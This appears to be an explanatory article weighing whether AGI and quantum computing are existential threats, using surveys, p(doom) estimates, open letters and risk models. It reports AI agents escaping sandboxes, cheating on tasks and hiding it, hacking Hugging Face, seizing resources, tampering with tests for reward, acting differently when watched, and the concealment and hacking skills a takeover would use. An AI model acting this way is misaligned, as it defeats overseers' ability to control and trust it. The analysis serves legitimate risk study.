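# Are artificial general intelligence and quantum computing existential threats? What expert surveys and risk assessments show

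## What the claim says and what would count as support

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that would match or exceed people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A quantum computer calculates using the quantum states of physical systems, such as single atoms, rather than the electronic switches of an ordinary computer. Commentators have called each an existential threat, meaning a danger to humanity's survival or long-term potential. Neither kind of disaster has happened, so nobody can settle the question by counting past cases. People point instead to surveys of researchers, forecasts, open letters signed by well-known people, and studies of how a catastrophe might unfold. Whether any of this supports the claim depends on what exactly the claim is, and the people who make it often leave that vague.

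### What "existential" means

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "existential risk" in 2002, but the definition in common use comes from his later paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013). The paper calls a risk existential if it threatens the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or "the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". In *The Precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) gives a shorter definition, a risk that threatens the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and distinguishes three possible outcomes: a world without humans, a world without civilization, or a civilization permanently stuck in a terrible form.

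In the debate about AI, an existential catastrophe usually means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. Extinction is the clearest case, but Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why a definition limited to it would be too narrow. A nuclear war might leave survivors at subsistence level who never rebuild an advanced civilization. A totalitarian regime might use new technology to take permanent control of the world. People would still exist in both futures, but most of what made the future worth having would be gone. Greaves also argues that the replacement of humanity by another intelligent and sentient kind of being, possibly an artificial one, need not be a catastrophe from an impartial point of view. Survey questions about AI, however, concern the human species.

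Permanent disempowerment, in which humans survive but never regain control over their future, is a form of lost potential that matters especially for AI. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that this could happen without any acute disaster, and even alongside material prosperity, if institutions kept handing decisions to machines until the process could not realistically be reversed. Someone who fears this and someone who fears extinction may give a pollster the same number, even though they have very different outcomes in mind.

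A global catastrophe is less severe than an existential one. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, notes that "global catastrophe" has no single precise definition. One proposed threshold is 10 million deaths, and another is 10% of the world's population, now more than 800 million people. Forecasting studies on AI have used a version of the higher threshold, an event that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, distinguish the two kinds of catastrophe by whether humanity could recover. The Black Death killed about a third of Europe's population, but the continent recovered. The claim that AI could do damage on that scale is weaker than the claim that it could end humanity or permanently ruin its future.

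Estimates of existential catastrophe are easily confused with estimates of broader catastrophe. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, appears on lists of "p(doom)" estimates (slang for a person's probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe) with a figure of 10–25%. But *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes him on the chance that something "goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". That covers extinction, but it could also cover a war or a collapse from which people recover.

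The term "existential threat" is also used loosely. Managers call a cheaper rival an existential threat to their company, and security engineers may call quantum computers an existential threat to encryption. They mean that the company, or a way of protecting data, may not survive. Such statements can be true, but they are not evidence about the survival of humanity without a further argument connecting the two.

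### The two technologies

Definitions of AGI vary, so any forecast that begins "once AGI arrives" depends on the definition used. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, the economists Growiec and Prettner (2026) prefer the term "transformative AI", meaning machines that can do every economically valuable task better than humans without help. They consider this a somewhat higher bar than AGI, and note that some prominent voices think AGI is already here. On most accounts, AGI is a candidate for an existential threat because it could plan and act. The worry about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human wishes and people can no longer correct or stop them, depends on those abilities.

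A quantum computer is much closer to the calculator. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or qubit, can be in a combination of the two. A quantum program manipulates many qubits together so that the paths to wrong answers tend to cancel and the paths to right ones reinforce each other. This works only for problems with a suitable structure, such as simulating molecules or factoring very large numbers, and offers no advantage for most everyday computing. Qubits are also fragile, and engineers need many imperfect ones to make a single reliable one. A quantum computer is called "cryptographically relevant" if it is large and reliable enough to break the public-key encryption now in wide use. Such a machine would have no goals and take no actions of its own, so it could contribute to the end of humanity only through what people do with its results or by making other dangers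 worse. Grey and Segerie use the term risk amplifier for conditions that make other dangers more likely or more severe. Their examples include commercial races and failures to coordinate, but the term also fits quantum computers.

### Three readings of the claim

The claim that AGI is an existential threat can mean that AGI *could* cause an existential catastrophe, by some route that nobody has ruled out. It can also mean that the probability of such a catastrophe is *too high to ignore*, or that AGI *probably will* cause one, with a probability above 50%. Each reading requires more evidence than the one before. The same is true of the claim about quantum computing.

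A single survey can support one reading and count heavily against another. A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered, with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. At least half therefore answered 5% or more, so they think AI could cause such an outcome. At least half also answered 5% or less, which is a clear rejection of the view that it probably will. The survey can't settle whether the risk is "too high to ignore", because that also depends on how much risk is acceptable.

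The answers also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares the researchers with an audience at Harvard University, who answered nearly the same question before the event began. The audience's mean was 50.5%, and their median fell in the 40–60% bracket. Those figures are close to even odds, which is borderline for "probably will". The gap between the groups does not show that either is wrong, because the audience had chosen to attend, the wording differed slightly, and AI had advanced for more than two years in between. But it does show that "people put the risk at 50%" means very little without specifying which people.

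### Four kinds of evidence

A survey records the answers respondents were willing to give, usually after a short time and without having to defend them. Surveys are the best way to find out how opinion varies across a field, but a much poorer way to find out whether those opinions are right, since skill at building AI systems is different from skill at predicting their effects on civilization.

A forecasting panel has fewer participants than a survey, but they are chosen more carefully and put in more effort. Organizers recruit experts, people with a record of accurate predictions, or both, and often have them exchange arguments and revise their forecasts. Forecasters usually have a reason to be accurate because they gain or lose by the outcome, but this incentive fails for extinction. Bostrom (2002) remarked in *Existential risks* that only a fool would bet on human extinction, because nobody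 would get paid whether they won or lost. Growiec and Prettner give a similar warning about Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, where users can safely predict survival because points will not matter if everybody dies. This might lower forecasts of extinction risk, but nobody knows by how much.

Public statements show people's readiness to endorse a sentence. The best-known one, from 2023, calls for reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 60% could both sign it in good conscience. The signatures are therefore good evidence that the signatories find the risk too high to ignore, but no evidence that they think extinction is likely.

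The strength of a risk assessment depends on its argument, not on how many people accept it. The assessor sets out how a catastrophe would happen and examines each step. For AI, Sienicki and Sienicki sketch a chain in which a hazardous process produces real-world effects, the effects spread, attempts to intervene fail, a civilization-wide catastrophe follows, and recovery fails. Each step needs its own support, since evidence for an early step does not establish the later ones. They decline to assign a probability to the whole chain. Bostrom points out that when an assessment does arrive at a very low probability, the chance of an undetected mistake in its reasoning may be larger than the risk it estimated.

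An assessment that omits a technology is harder to interpret. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review of possible causes of human extinction covers volcanoes, engineered diseases, nuclear war, AI and particle physics experiments, but does not mention quantum computing. Specialists may see no way for quantum computers to cause extinction, or hardly anyone may have studied the question.

All four kinds of evidence rest on judgment to some degree. Bostrom uses "probability" here to mean the degree of belief an ideally reasonable observer would hold given the available evidence. Surveys and panels collect the beliefs of actual observers in the hope that they come close to the ideal observer's.

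### Median and mean

Reports of the same survey can differ by a factor of three because some writers quote the median and others the mean. Suppose ten people give these probabilities of catastrophe:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40 and 77%

The median is the middle of the ordered list. With ten answers, it is halfway between the fifth and sixth, which are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of people, which is 160 divided by 10, or 16%. These answers are invented, but their median and mean are almost exactly the same as those of the 2023 researchers' answers.

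Seven of the ten people gave an answer below the mean. The two most worried account for 117 of the 160 total percentage points. If the person at 77% moved to 97%, the mean would rise to 18% and the median would not change. The mean is still the right figure for someone who has no idea which of the ten to trust and would pick one at random, and it keeps information about the worried minority that the median discards. But "the average expert says 16%" suggests a typical person with that opinion, and no such person is on the list. For the three readings, it is often more useful to count people. Eight of the ten think a catastrophe is possible, and one thinks it is probable.

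People can give similar estimates of p(doom) for different reasons. Growiec and Prettner break p(doom) into four steps: transformative AI arrives, it takes over the important decisions, its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, or, if they don't, they come to conflict with it later and nobody can correct them. Someone who gives each step a 50% chance ends up at about 19%. Someone who is certain that the technology will arrive, but gives takeover and initial conflict 30% each and later failure 50%, ends up at about 20%. Their survey answers would look nearly the same, even though the first person thinks the technology may never arrive.

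### How much risk makes a threat

Whether a 5% risk is acceptable depends on the outcome. It is negligible for rain, but an airline would ground a plane that had a 5% chance of crashing. Growiec and Prettner try to work out the highest acceptable risk of extinction from AI. They imagine a benevolent planner choosing between two futures for everyone. In the safe one, consumption grows by 1.75% a year. In the other, transformative AI raises growth to 30% a year, but with probability *p* everyone dies at the outset. If *W*₀ is the total welfare of the safe future, *W*₁ is that of the fast one if everyone survives, and extinction counts as zero, the planner should choose the fast future only if (1 − *p*) × *W*₁ is greater than *W*₀. The highest acceptable risk is therefore 1 − *W*₀/*W*₁.

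With their preferred settings, including a 3% yearly discount on future welfare, the limit is 0.28%, or about one in 360. (One passage of the paper gives 0.0028%, but its table and discussion support 0.28%.) The researchers' median of 5% is about eighteen times that limit.

The result depends heavily on a parameter for risk aversion, which sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At 1.5, the preferred value, welfare has a ceiling. People who are already well off are close to it, so even extremely fast growth can add little to their welfare, while extinction would take away nearly all of it. At a value of 1 there is no ceiling, and the planner will accept a 45% chance of extinction. The economist Charles Jones found earlier that without a ceiling the gains from growth can outweigh a large risk. Growiec and Prettner also concede that the case for accepting the risk would be stronger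 if AI cured diseases and reduced other risks.

A less visible assumption matters nearly as much. The published limits correspond to a starting consumption of 47,000 units, where one unit is the subsistence level at which the model gives life a value of zero. The figure looks like a yearly sum in dollars, which would put subsistence at a dollar a year. If subsistence costs $470 a year instead, the starting level is 100 units, and the same formulas give quite different limits:

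| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, start at 47,000 units | Highest acceptable risk, start at 100 units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 64% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 6% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 0.5% |

At the preferred risk aversion, the limit now lies just above the researchers' median and well below their mean, so the model does not provide an official threshold for a "threat". It still supports the conclusion that, for a planner with moderate or high risk aversion, a danger can be unacceptable at a probability far below 50%. Saying that an AI catastrophe probably won't happen would therefore be a poor reply to such a planner's concern about a warning.

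Someone may also accept a risk that they cannot ignore. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the planner who would take a 45% gamble for the sake of growth would also give up 87.5% of all consumption, every year, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. Bostrom's argument applies to even smaller risks. If Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future lives, then cutting the risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives in expectation. This reasoning gives full value to future people who may never exist, which, as Greaves notes, some ethical theories reject. If this reasoning makes every probability above zero too high to ignore, then "too high to ignore" hardly differs from "could", and AGI and quantum computing would both qualify if anyone described a conceivable way for them to cause disaster.

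## The view that advanced AI could end humanity

The main argument that AI could end humanity has five steps:

1. People can build AI that outperforms them at nearly everything.
2. The goals of such an AI may differ from the ones its makers intended.
3. Most goals give a capable system reason to gain power and resist correction.
4. Competition discourages developers from taking the time to prevent this.
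5. Humans could therefore permanently lose control of their future, or die.

*The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast et al., 2025) gives one of the fullest versions of this view. It was posted on the forum LessWrong and comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about AI. It argues that we should expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people in science, strategy and everything else, with roughly today's understanding. Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (making AI do what people intend), gives a shorter and less certain version in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), published when he joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit. Both versions are about superintelligence, and they treat AGI as dangerous mainly because it might quickly lead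 there.

### AI that outperforms people

Bensinger and colleagues see no reason for progress to stop at the human level. In the game of Go, AI went from never having beaten a professional to never losing to the strongest ones within a year. Go has fixed rules and a clear winner, which makes it much easier to practise than running a company or a war, so the example proves little on its own. Recent evidence is broader. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano pointed to hundreds of mathematical results that OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced in about a month. This premise now has the best support of the five.

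How far and how fast AI would surpass people is less clear. Christiano worries that AI will soon do AI research by itself, so that each improvement to the software also makes it better at finding the next one. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Suppose each doubling of AI capability doubles the research done per month. If the next doubling needs 1.5 times as much research as the last, it arrives in three-quarters of the time, and progress speeds up. If it needs three times as much research, it takes 1.5 times as long, and progress slows down.

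Christiano calls the existing evidence on this "very uncertain". He thinks the loop might be strong enough to overcome both diminishing returns and shortages of computing power. In that case, six months of fully automated research could bring more algorithmic progress than the nearly ten years since the introduction of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models.

In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher concedes that current language models need extraordinary amounts of data to become competent and learn only superficially after training. The researcher used to find these weaknesses reassuring, but now expects the models' ability to "steer the world" to keep growing rapidly despite them.

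### Goals nobody intended

Developers shape an AI's goals through training rather than writing them in code. In reinforcement learning, the system tries different actions, and developers reward the attempts that score well. The system learns to do whatever earned the reward, which may only resemble what the developers wanted. If the score for a programming task depends on passing a set of tests, the system can earn full marks by either repairing the program or tampering with the tests.

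Something similar happened on a larger scale in the summer of 2026. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, describes how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment to cheat on their assigned tasks, concealed what they were doing, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Anthropic safety researcher Samuel Marks thinks his field has no reliable way to align such systems, only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarizes Christiano's view that no single current approach is more likely than not to let people control a superintelligence.

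Nolan also reports AI executives' reply that more powerful models seem to follow their users' intentions better most of the time, even if a lapse by such a model can do more harm. If the trend continued, the premise might no longer hold by the time it mattered. The researcher Jacob Hilton was similarly hopeful in an older interview, AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence*. He found the failures of the time easy to explain and could easily imagine reducing them with more training data, though perhaps not in future models.

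These hopes are hard to test. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* warns that models increasingly recognize when people are watching them, so good behavior in a test reveals little about behavior elsewhere. That is a sensible reason to distrust reassuring results, but it is also awkward for the premise, because hardly any test result could then count strongly against it.

### Power as a means

A system with the goal of curing cancer can't cure it if someone switches the system off or changes its goal, and it will probably make faster progress with more computers and money. The same is true of a system with the goal of winning at chess or maximizing a meaningless score. Systems with very different final goals therefore have reason to take the same intermediate steps, such as avoiding shutdown and acquiring resources, an idea known as instrumental convergence. The argument applies to systems that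 plan competently, even if they have no malice or survival instinct.

For years this was almost purely theoretical. In the AI Impacts interview, Hilton saw no empirical evidence of power-seeking in the models of the time. The 2026 incidents partly changed that. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that coordinated over the summer to cheat on tasks and to acquire resources and internet access. The premise predicts this behavior, which hardly anyone would have asked for.

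This behavior is still far from what the argument requires. The agents sought access to complete short assignments, while a takeover would require a system, or many systems together, to pursue control consistently against the resistance of a whole society. Also, even if most conceivable goals favor seizing power, developers don't pick goals at random. They try to train systems that stay within their instructions and accept being switched off. This premise therefore depends heavily on the previous one, because if alignment works well enough, it doesn't matter whether most goals favor seizing power.

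### The race

Martin compares the position of the leading AI companies to a prisoner's dilemma. Anthropic and OpenAI might both prefer that everyone slow down, but each would fall behind by slowing down alone and gain by continuing while the other slowed, so both continue. They also have a financial reason to continue. Both have been preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and AI stocks fell in September 2026 after their leaders called for a slowdown. Nolan quotes a departing Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, who described its staff as "locked in a race to get there first" because they trust no rival to be as responsible.

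This premise is about human behavior, so people can make it false. The leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI all supported slowing down that September. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reports that OpenAI held back a powerful model the same month, although OpenAI and Anthropic also launched new ones. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, says in that article that the companies exaggerate how far this is purely a coordination problem and should "just slow down". Christiano told Patel that if everyone at OpenAI and Anthropic agreed on a pause, it would be reasonably likely to happen. The dilemma is real, but a few companies with the same stated fear are more likely to escape it than thousands of anonymous competitors would be.

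### From lost control to extinction

How could software kill everyone? In an essay for TIME, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, argues that a superintelligent system would need only four types of skill. *Media Monitor* (2026) summarizes them:

- hacking, to take over computers and move between them
- persuasion, to get humans to act on its behalf
- concealing its thoughts from humans
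- planning and coordination among many agents

Irving considers these very close to the abilities that companies deliberately train for. The first and last appeared in the Hugging Face attack, along with some concealment.

Still, the list explains how an AI might gain power and avoid being stopped much better than it explains how eight billion people would die. Advocates usually suggest either that the AI might kill people because they could interfere with its plans, or that its projects might use up what people need to live, even if it had nothing against them. Either is conceivable for a system with overwhelming power, but neither has a precedent. Researchers at the policy institute RAND have examined how hard it would be to kill everyone by particular methods.

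Christiano expects that if people build superintelligence without better alignment, they will permanently lose control of it. He is more cautious about what happens next, saying that most people could die, which is still short of extinction. But permanent loss of control already counts as an existential catastrophe, so someone can accept the argument as a case for existential risk while doubting that extinction would follow.

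This view concerns AI more advanced than the systems of 2026. The International AI Safety Report of that year, cited in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026), found that current systems can't cause humanity to lose control. To do so, they would have to become much better at long-term planning and at resisting shutdown, among other things.

### Misuse and gradual disempowerment

Humans could also use a perfectly obedient AI to cause a catastrophe. This route does not depend on the second and third premises, since the harmful goals belong to people. The usual example is an engineered disease, which AI could help a small group design. Martin points to a 2026 report by Anthropic that users in unnamed countries had tried to use its Claude models for research that could aid in building biological weapons. Experts disagreed about how alarming this was. The report is evidence that some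 people are trying, but they would still have to make and spread a weapon. Extinction would also require that no isolated group survived, and few attackers would want a weapon that also kills them and everyone on their side. The case for misuse as a route to mass death is stronger than the case for loss of control, but it is probably weaker when the outcome is extinction.

Gradual disempowerment, in which institutions keep handing decisions to machines, requires no attacker or rebellion. The AI industry has already taken early steps of this kind. Anthropic's filing for its share offering disclosed that Claude writes over 90% of its own code, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). But people can delegate work without losing the ability to take it back, just as they have depended on electricity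 for a century without losing control of the power grid. Gradual disempowerment becomes an existential threat only if the delegation is irreversible, and nobody has a good way to measure how close a society is to that point.

Gradual dependence on AI could also make a sudden loss of control fatal. Christiano, quoted in Fortune (2023), thought humanity was more likely to die because people deployed AI everywhere and these systems then turned against them than because AI "comes out of the blue and kills everyone".

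### The wording of the public statements

Many well-known people have signed statements about the dangers of AI, but these differ a lot in what they commit a signatory to.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a statement calling for the world to make reducing the risk of extinction from AI a priority. The statement is one sentence long and doesn't specify how or when AI could cause extinction, or what policies to adopt. Bensinger and colleagues note that its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living AI scientists. The statement is now more than three years old, and AI systems were much weaker when people signed it.

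The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence went further on policy, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology, displays the statement with 134,015 signatures. The demand itself contains no claim about how likely extinction is, so someone who mainly feared mass unemployment or a concentration of power could also support it.

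In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which now has 1,386 signatories. They say there is a "real risk" that AI development accelerates "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to create tools for slowing automated AI research if that becomes necessary, but they do not ask for a slowdown now. The statement doesn't mention extinction, and its first sentence is about how AI could help create a dramatically better future. Some of the personal comments are much darker. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote of a "deadly race" in which people must coordinate "to survive", but the other signatories did not endorse his comment.

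The most recent is *The MisAnthropic Statement* of November 2026, which accuses Anthropic of hypocrisy for presenting itself as the safe company while racing to build AI that Anthropic itself says "could concentrate power and escape human control". Signing it requires no opinion on extinction, and the signatories probably have very different ones. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, found Nobel and Turing laureates among the signatories, along with Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster technological progress under the name "Beff Jezos". Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, also signed.

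The Future of Life Institute made much stronger claims when it announced that statement. It said experts agree that AI able to build itself "could cost millions of lives". Its president, Anthony Aguirre, spoke of a threat to billions of lives, and its chair, Max Tegmark, referred to Anthropic executives' warnings about human extinction within a decade. A few million deaths would be horrific, but they would fall short of even the 10 million sometimes used to define a global catastrophe. The signatories endorsed only the statement, so anyone who cites them as believing that AI could cause extinction is attributing the announcement's claims to them.

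### Individual warnings and estimates

Individual researchers have been more direct. In September 2026, Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" this decade. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) reproduces his post along with replies from two colleagues. Coxon's claim is that other people believe this outcome is possible. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He also wrote that "the risk from present models is low", as Gaydio reported. His worry is a superintelligence that arises when AI builds smarter versions of itself. GDN Online observed that he did not explain how the deaths would happen. Marks wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction "or similarly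 bad outcomes", a broader category than the killing of all humans that Hubinger described.

Later that month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said in a video testimonial described by The Jerusalem Post that he saw at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he called "ridiculously high". In a TIME essay in October, Irving put the chance that "we all die" at about 50%. He explained that he was not claiming precision. The number reflects his uncertainty about which side is right in several basic debates about AI, which he doesn't expect anyone to resolve in time.

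Christiano has given several estimates, which vary with the question asked. In 2023 he put the chance of an AI takeover that leaves many or most humans dead at 10–20% (Bove, 2023, *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a ‘10 to 20% chance’*). His 2026 estimates cover shorter periods.

| Person and date | Estimate | Event | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, May 2023 | 10–20% | AI takeover, many or most humans dead | Not specified | Bove |
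| Christiano, September 2026 | 4%; 15% | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | One year; three years | Christiano |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Above 10% | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Axios |
| Nanda, September 2026 | At least 10% | Human extinction | Not specified | The Jerusalem Post |
| Irving, October 2026 | About 50% | Everyone dies | No deadline; the next two to ten years decide | Irving |
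| Christiano, November 2026 | About 10% | AI takeover | One year | Constantin |

The table's seven estimates describe different events over different periods, so averaging them would be meaningless. Only three are clearly about everyone dying.

Christiano's one-year estimate rose from 4% to about 10% in roughly ten weeks. The wording changed from "loss of control" to "takeover", but the two are close enough that most of the increase is probably a change of mind. In November he also gave superintelligence a roughly one-in-three chance of arriving in the next twelve months without a slowdown. If a takeover requires superintelligence, he is implicitly giving a superintelligence built that soon at least a 30% chance of taking over (10% divided by 33%). Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, paraphrases him as giving a 50% chance of disaster if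 developers press ahead as fast as they can. The 10%, 30% and 50% figures all date from the same month, but each describes a different risk.

Hinton's estimates have also varied. Bensinger and colleagues quote him at 10% over 20 years and, in April 2024, at more than 50%. Scribner reports that in August 2026 he said 10–20% and added that anyone who gives such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess". At the extremes, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, while the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark spoke only of a "non-zero chance", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Co-Founder Warns There Is 'Non-Zero Chance' AI Could Kill Everyone*. Clark's phrase would be true of almost any danger, so it supports only the claim that AI could end humanity.

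### What signatures can show

Some skeptics suspect that AI companies talk about danger to make their products seem powerful, as Huamani (2026) notes in *‘Gambling with our lives’*. This explanation fits a chief executive better than it fits Coxon, who told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested. Researchers who publicly call their employer's plans inadequate also take a risk. It's therefore reasonable to believe that many of them mean what they say, though they may still be wrong.

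The signatures and warnings show that people leading AI development worry about losing control of it, contrary to the common claim that only outsiders and cranks do. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI signed *Pacing the Frontier*, as did Anthropic's chief executive and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. These people know how the systems work and have seen models that the public has not.

A list of signatures can't show how common a view is, because we don't know how many people considered signing. 1,386 signatures would be 46% of 3,000 people who had seriously considered it, but less than 5% of 30,000. Even knowing that number would not help much, since a petition doesn't record disagreement. A person who didn't sign may have disagreed, never seen the text, feared trouble at work, or shared the concern but disliked the proposed policy.

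When the GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) copied the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, it had 1,134 entries, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic accounted for 533, or 47%, and OpenAI for 330. Google, a far larger company, had 191 and Meta 62. The difference could mean that Anthropic's staff are more worried, that worried people choose to work there, or that colleagues there shared the link more actively. The statement correctly describes the signatories as employees of AI companies, but not all of them are AI researchers. They include a recruiter, an account executive and a content producer.

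The same caution applies to the individual estimates. All four people in the table work on AI safety, a field that attracts people who already think the danger is large. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, argues that the competitive culture of the leading labs and of San Francisco amplifies any concern about AI, and that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were already very anxious a year earlier. Marks's remark that more senior employees are more concerned might suggest the concern is well founded, if seniority brings better information, but it is one person's impression of his colleagues. Measuring how common the fear is requires choosing a group in advance, asking all of its members or a random sample, and counting the low answers along with the high ones. Even then, the results describe only the group chosen, such as AI safety leaders.

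## The view that the extinction warning is mistaken or premature

People reject the extinction warning for at least four reasons, which both they and their opponents tend to conflate. Some think AI will not soon have the abilities or drives that a takeover would require. Some expect very capable AI but think it will spread slowly and stay under the control of ordinary institutions. Others say that killing or permanently subduing all humans is far harder than causing a disaster. And some object to talk of extinction itself, because they think it diverts attention from present harms or serves the AI industry. A person can hold any one of these views without the others. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, for instance, expects superintelligence eventually but doubts that it would wipe out humanity.

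### Missing abilities and drives

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, is the best-known skeptic of this kind. He has argued for years that language models understand too little about the physical world, and plan too poorly, to reach human-level intelligence at any size. This challenges the first premise of the argument for extinction, that people can build AI that outperforms them at nearly everything. He also challenges the third premise, that most goals give a capable system reason to gain power. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, that humans have that drive because they evolved as social animals, and that engineers have no reason to build it into a machine.

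LeCun's point about drives is a stronger argument against the fear of malicious AI than against the premise itself, because instrumental convergence doesn't require an evolved urge. His argument is stronger if he means that engineers can build systems that stop on command, but that depends on whether alignment works.

The incidents of summer 2026 have not changed Yann LeCun's mind. *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026) reports his view that the agents that hacked Hugging Face did exactly what people had asked of them. He blames the "leaky" sandboxes, the closed environments that were supposed to contain them. Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning, also sees bad engineering. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview with Cerf (2026), he says that chemical engineers would never allow explosions just to see how badly things could go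 wrong. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agents escaped during a hacking test for which their safety filters were off, which supports both men's views.

The agents got out because their sandboxes were leaky, and they were hacking because of the test, but neither fact explains very well why they cheated on their tasks and concealed it. LeCun's diagnosis is also less comforting than he makes it sound, because he calls the incidents "totally preventable" but also thinks many AI labs lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If the companies building the most capable systems can't prevent such incidents, that is a reason to worry about their next systems.

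The argument about AI's abilities is much weaker than it was. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) collected older versions of it, including claims that superintelligence was hundreds or thousands of years away and that worrying about it was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The survey is hardly neutral, since it sorts skeptics by the mistake they supposedly make. In November 2026, the computer scientist Vincent Conitzer found it very hard to name a concrete task that AI researchers would confidently say AI won't be able to do for a long time. His paper, *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, is about AI that designs a better AI, which designs a better one still, and so on.

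Conitzer tried a small version himself by asking an AI system, as an ordinary user, to train the largest language model it could from scratch. It did so from that single request, and when he asked for improvements, it tried and evaluated several, with some success. The new model was poor, as expected with so little computing power. The experiment showed that AI can carry out many of the steps on its own, but not that it can think of radically new ones.

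As of late 2026, skeptics can no longer say that AI can't program, do mathematics or work coherently for long periods. They can still reasonably doubt that it can run AI research without people, act effectively in the physical world, or pursue a plan for years against determined opposition. Those are large gaps, but companies are working on all of them, so the skeptics' argument is now mostly that the warning is premature rather than mistaken.

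Jordan goes further and calls superintelligence science fiction. By his account, Hinton argues that scientists have worked out how the brain learns, that engineers can reproduce this in silicon, and that they can then make endless copies and combine what the copies learn. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. But companies already run many copies of a model at once, and his criticism doesn't apply to Paul Christiano's argument for rapid progress, which doesn't depend on how the brain works.

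### Slow spread and ordinary control

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI will probably keep getting more capable indefinitely. But they object in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, that capability alone changes little. Someone has to turn a new method into a product, and then people and organizations have to rearrange their work around it. This took decades with electricity. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners had redesigned the buildings around production lines, and the benefits hardly showed in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station.

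Safety concerns slow progress further. The program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any human within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took over two decades because nobody could let them practise freely on public roads. According to the essay, progress will be similarly slow wherever mistakes have serious consequences.

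Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer to control AI by stopping it from gaining power. To cause a catastrophe, an AI must first gain power and then use it against people. Those who fear extinction tend to doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to give the AI the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that a system would have to prove itself in minor jobs before anyone trusted it with major ones, and that one that took instructions too literally would fail early. They can therefore accept that AI may have the wrong goals and still reject the final premise, that humans could permanently lose control.

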